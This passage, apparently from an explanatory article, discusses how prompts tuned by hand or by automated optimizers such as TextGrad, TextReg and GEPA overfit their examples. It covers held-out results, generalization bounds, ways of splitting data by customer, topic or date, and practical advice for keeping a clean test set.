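| Puzzle | Plain "think step by step" prompt | TextGrad | TextReg |
|---|---|---|---|
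| Ordering, 3 objects, held-out | 91.0 | 92.2 | 91.5 |
| Ordering, 5 objects | 55.2 | 49.8 | 56.9 |
| Ordering, 7 objects | 49.3 | 46.1 | 51.5 |
| Swaps, 3 objects, held-out | 84.5 | 89.8 | 86.0 |
| Swaps, 5 objects | 56.5 | 59.4 | 68.4 |
| Swaps, 7 objects | 52.0 | 57.7 | 64.1 |

A developer who looked only at held-out puzzles with three objects would have chosen TextGrad for both tasks, but its prompts did worse than the plain prompt on the longer ordering puzzles. The shop would have the same problem if it tuned and checked a prompt on separate sets of messages that each concerned one order, then received messages about two orders.

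In a comparison using the seven-object puzzles and two of the models, TextGrad's average prompt grew from 41 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 351 over 12 rounds of rewriting, while accuracy fell from 42.0% to 39.8%. TextReg's prompts grew to 160 tokens, and accuracy rose to 47.0%.

Fu and colleagues describe a wasteful prompt as one that is both long and full of narrow rules, and write this as

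$$I = L\,(1-s),$$

where $L$ is the prompt's length in tokens and $s$ is the average share of inputs to which its rules apply. For a task of counting vegetables, "list each item before counting" applies to every question, while "count tomatoes as vegetables" applies to a few. The researchers don't calculate $s$, since nobody can measure it directly. Their program instead works as follows:

1. A model sorts each proposed correction into a general rule, a patch for one case or a change of style, and discards patches and style changes. A running list of earlier rules helps it recognise corrections that keep coming up.
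2. After each rewrite, the program checks whether the prompt has grown by more than 20%, and a model judges whether its rules have become narrower. If either has happened, the program asks for a shorter or more general wording.
3. The next rewrite takes in both the corrections and this request, and the corrections have priority.

A simple penalty on length did worse than TextReg on all four sets of longer puzzles, so brevity alone doesn't explain the improvement. Extra computing explains some of it. TextReg makes about twice as many calls to the rewriting model as TextGrad. When the researchers gave TextGrad a similar number of calls by letting it choose among eight rewrites in each round, TextReg's lead shrank to between 0.5 and 5.4 points. The lead was also only 1.0 to 2.2 points on a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B. TextReg improved results in these experiments, but the gain may be small for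 current models, which are stronger than any of those tested.

### A prompt that held up on new notes

Some tuned prompts show hardly any gap. Murin (2026), in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, wrote three different prompts for extracting the same facts about a hospital patient. With each prompt, a model filled in fields, such as whether the notes mention kidney injury, with "yes", "no" or "not documented". Across 150 notes, one prompt's answers often differed from those of the other two in consistent ways. A program then revised that prompt in two rounds, which cut the disagreements it targeted from 547 to 75.

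Murin had set aside another 150 notes and used them once, after the last revision. The typical agreement between prompts was 0.70 on both sets, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. It was 0.66 on 1,000 further notes and 0.65 on 5,000.

This prompt might have overfitted less because the program made few revisions and aimed them at patterns that recurred across many notes. Each note also had 17 fields, so the 150 notes supplied 2,550 answers per prompt.

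This evidence is limited, though, because three prompts can agree on a wrong answer. The program revised only one prompt, and the overall figure includes the agreement between the two it left alone. Murin also doesn't report the agreement on the held-out notes before the revisions, so we can compare only the final agreement on the two sets, not the gains. The study shows that tuning doesn't always leave a visible gap, but not that 150 examples are enough to prevent one.

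### Generalization bounds for prompts

Theory gives another reason to expect modest overfitting. A *generalization bound* is an upper limit on a prompt's true error rate, calculated from its error rate on the examples used to tune it. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, derive such limits for prompts tuned on few examples. A standard form, for a single chosen prompt, is

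$$R \le \hat R + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P) + \ln(m/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

Here $R$ is the true error rate, $\hat R$ is the error rate on $m$ examples, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong. $P$ is the probability that a language model would write this exact prompt before seeing the examples. A short, natural instruction has a much higher $P$ than a long one full of exceptions.

$P$ follows the same idea as the example of the 20 prompts. Few prompts are short and natural, so it is hard to find one that does well by luck, but someone who searches the far larger number of long, strange prompts can fit almost any set of test examples. The formula therefore adds a larger allowance for an unlikely prompt. Because the allowance covers every prompt in advance, it remains valid after the developer picks the best one.

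In the experiment, the prompts asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to identify hate speech in online comments. One program searched for the prompt with the lowest limit and found "Is this hate speech?" A model given a short description of the task would write those exact words about once in 36 million attempts, so $\ln(1/P)$ is 17.4. With 200 examples and $\delta$ at 10%, the formula adds 25 percentage points to the measured error rate. When the program tuned for accuracy alone, it produced a longer prompt that listed race, religion and other characteristics. That prompt's $\ln(1/P)$ was 83.3, which would add 48 points.

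Madras and colleagues used a related formula and 150 to 300 examples. Their upper limit on the short prompt's error rate was 46.8%, while its error rate on test comments was 11.2%. That limit is far too loose for deciding whether to release a prompt, but most earlier limits for small sets exceeded 100% and so ruled out no error rate at all. The researchers also cite 2023 work on much larger image datasets, in which limits were often within a few percentage points of the true error.

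The short prompt had an error rate of 13.1% on the tuning examples and did slightly better on new comments. The long prompt's error rate rose from 8.7% on the tuning examples to 14.1% on new comments. We would expect this from the theory, but the margins of error on the test results overlap, and the comparison covers only one pair of prompts on one task.

The formula assumes that the examples are independent of one another, so five messages from the same customer don't count as five independent examples. The model and the description that determine $P$ must not depend on the examples that determine $\hat R$, unless the calculation allows for it. Most importantly, the new inputs must come from the same source as the examples. If the shop tunes a prompt on 10,000 invented complaints, the formula gives a tight limit on its errors with other invented complaints but no limit on its errors with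 real ones. It also gives no limit on errors with new messages if the kind of messages customers send has changed since the developer collected the examples.

This also bears on Dingler's claim. A developer who writes a page of plain instructions and corrects a few faults has probably tried few versions of the prompt. One who has patched the same prompt after every complaint for two years has tried more and has more reason to worry about overfitting. "Manual overfitting" seems a fair name for the risk in the second case, but too strong a description of all prompting by hand.

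### Splitting the examples

Developers usually guard against this by dividing the examples into three sets. Suppose the shop has 300 labelled messages. The developer can use the failures among the first 100 to revise the prompt, use the next 100 to choose between versions, and run the chosen version on the last 100. The final score would not be inflated by narrow rules or lucky selection, and a score of 84% would have a margin of error of about 7 points.

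The development set is less useful when the model rewriting the prompt can see it. In Mitra and Mahmud's program, GPT-5 received the development examples that each revision had fixed or broken, so the development set influenced the rules and was also used to choose the winning revision. Mitra and Mahmud therefore treat development scores as tuning results.

A shop with only 40 messages has too few to split three ways, since the final set would have only 13. It would do better to use all 40 for revising the prompt, then test the finished prompt on the next 100 customers' messages. These make a good held-out set because they didn't exist while the developer was revising the prompt. Since they come from real use, they can also show whether the original 40 came from an unrepresentative source.

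A held-out set becomes less reliable as people keep consulting it. Once someone reads a failure and changes a sentence of the prompt in response, that message is no longer a fair test. Choosing the best of ten versions by their scores on the set has the same effect on the whole set. Researchers make this mistake too. According to Mitra and Mahmud, the first round of refinement in the 2026 study *Trace2Policy* drew on errors from its held-out examples. A shop can follow Murin's strict rule of using the set only once by drawing a new held-out set for each major release and moving the old one into the development set.

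### Dividing by customer, topic or date

Random splitting can put near-copies in both the set used to revise the prompt and the held-out set. One customer may write three times about the same boots. If two of those messages guide the revision and the third is held out, a narrow rule about pinching boots will pass a test meant to expose it. Keeping all of a customer's messages in one set prevents this, as does keeping together all synthetic messages from one template.

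Lumer and colleagues measured a small version of this effect. Their winning prompts gained 0.112 on new questions from the same articles as the rewriting questions, compared with 0.079 on questions about other topics. The difference could be due to chance, since there were only 96 new questions.

Splitting the examples by topic is a harder test, because it measures whether the prompt works on topics that weren't used to revise it. This suits a research system that people will ask about anything, but it suits the shop less well, because next month's customers will ask about returns again. If the developer held out every message about returns, the held-out score would be for a prompt revised without any examples of the shop's second most common topic.

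Splitting examples by date is often closer to the real situation. GEPA's creators tuned prompts on competition mathematics problems from 2022 to 2024 and tested them on problems from 2025, running each one five times, according to Mitra and Mahmud's comparison of methods. The shop could tune on messages from March and test on messages from April. A fall in the score might come from overfitting or drift. Running the original prompt on both months helps to tell them apart, since drift would affect it too.

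### Shorter prompts and better feedback

Lumer and colleagues removed all the memorised answers from their winning prompts and kept the general advice, such as putting one claim with each citation and checking that the page supports it. On 100 held-out questions, the shortened prompts gained 0.047 over the original, more than half of the full prompts' gain of 0.083. The difference between the two gains could easily be chance. The two longest candidates in their search had also scored worse on the development questions than the version they were based on.

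Cutting narrow rules can also remove important ones. The shop's rule about injuries is the most important in the prompt, but it applies to one message in 1,000, so by the measure in *TextReg* it is about as narrow as a rule can be. A program that dropped narrow rules automatically might remove it, and the scores on a small test set wouldn't change. The developer can instead ask whether each rule would make sense to somebody who had never seen the example behind it. The injury rule would, as would a rule that shoes worn only indoors count as unworn, but the rule about pinching boots wouldn't.

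The feedback that the rewriting model receives also matters. Lumer and colleagues usually told the model which part of the score was low, for example because a cited page didn't support the claim. When they gave it only a single number, the average score on 120 held-out questions fell by 0.021 instead of rising by 0.075. They ran each setup only twice. Grading every answer three times made the results steadier but didn't increase the gain.

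### Comparing versions item by item

Two versions of a prompt can have nearly the same score but get different examples right. On the hearsay test set, the new prompt for GPT-4.1 Mini fixed seven answers and broke six, for a net gain of one. Mitra and Mahmud recommend reporting how many answers were fixed, how many were broken, and the sum, which they call *churn*. In five of their nine combinations of task and model, churn was at least five times the net change.

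For a shop, the answers that a new prompt breaks are often the more urgent ones, because customers were getting good replies before. Some verdicts change only because of the model's randomness. When the researchers ran an unchanged prompt twice on 42 examples, one verdict changed. A developer can therefore run the old prompt twice to estimate how many verdicts change by chance, and compare that with how many change under the new prompt.

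Counting fixed and broken answers doesn't prevent overfitting. In the ten extra hearsay runs, GPT-5 received a list of these answers in five runs and no list in the other five. With the list, its answers to an average of 3.1 of the 25 examples it worked on changed each round, compared with 5.2 without it, but test accuracy fell in both groups. A developer can safely count the broken answers on the held-out set, but after reading them to find out why they broke, the developer can no longer use that set as an independent test.

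### Advice for prompt-optimization tools

Most published advice on these tools is about guiding the search. Lumer and colleagues report that Decagon, which has written about using GEPA in production, recommends about 20 to 100 examples and warns that prompts grow long unless their length is limited. GEPA's developers warn against showing the rewriting model too many examples at once. In another tool, SkillOpt, the rewriting model's instructions prohibit writing particular answers into the prompt. SkillOpt also limits the size of each edit and accepts an edit only if it passes a check on separate examples.

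These are sensible precautions against narrow rules. But a tool that tests every edit on the same separate examples is using them to choose the prompt, so it can still pick one that scores well on them by chance. And 20 to 100 examples may be enough to find a better prompt but too few to measure how well it performs. A developer who uses such a tool should therefore keep another set of examples, preferably real messages, that the tool never receives, and run only the original and final prompts on it.
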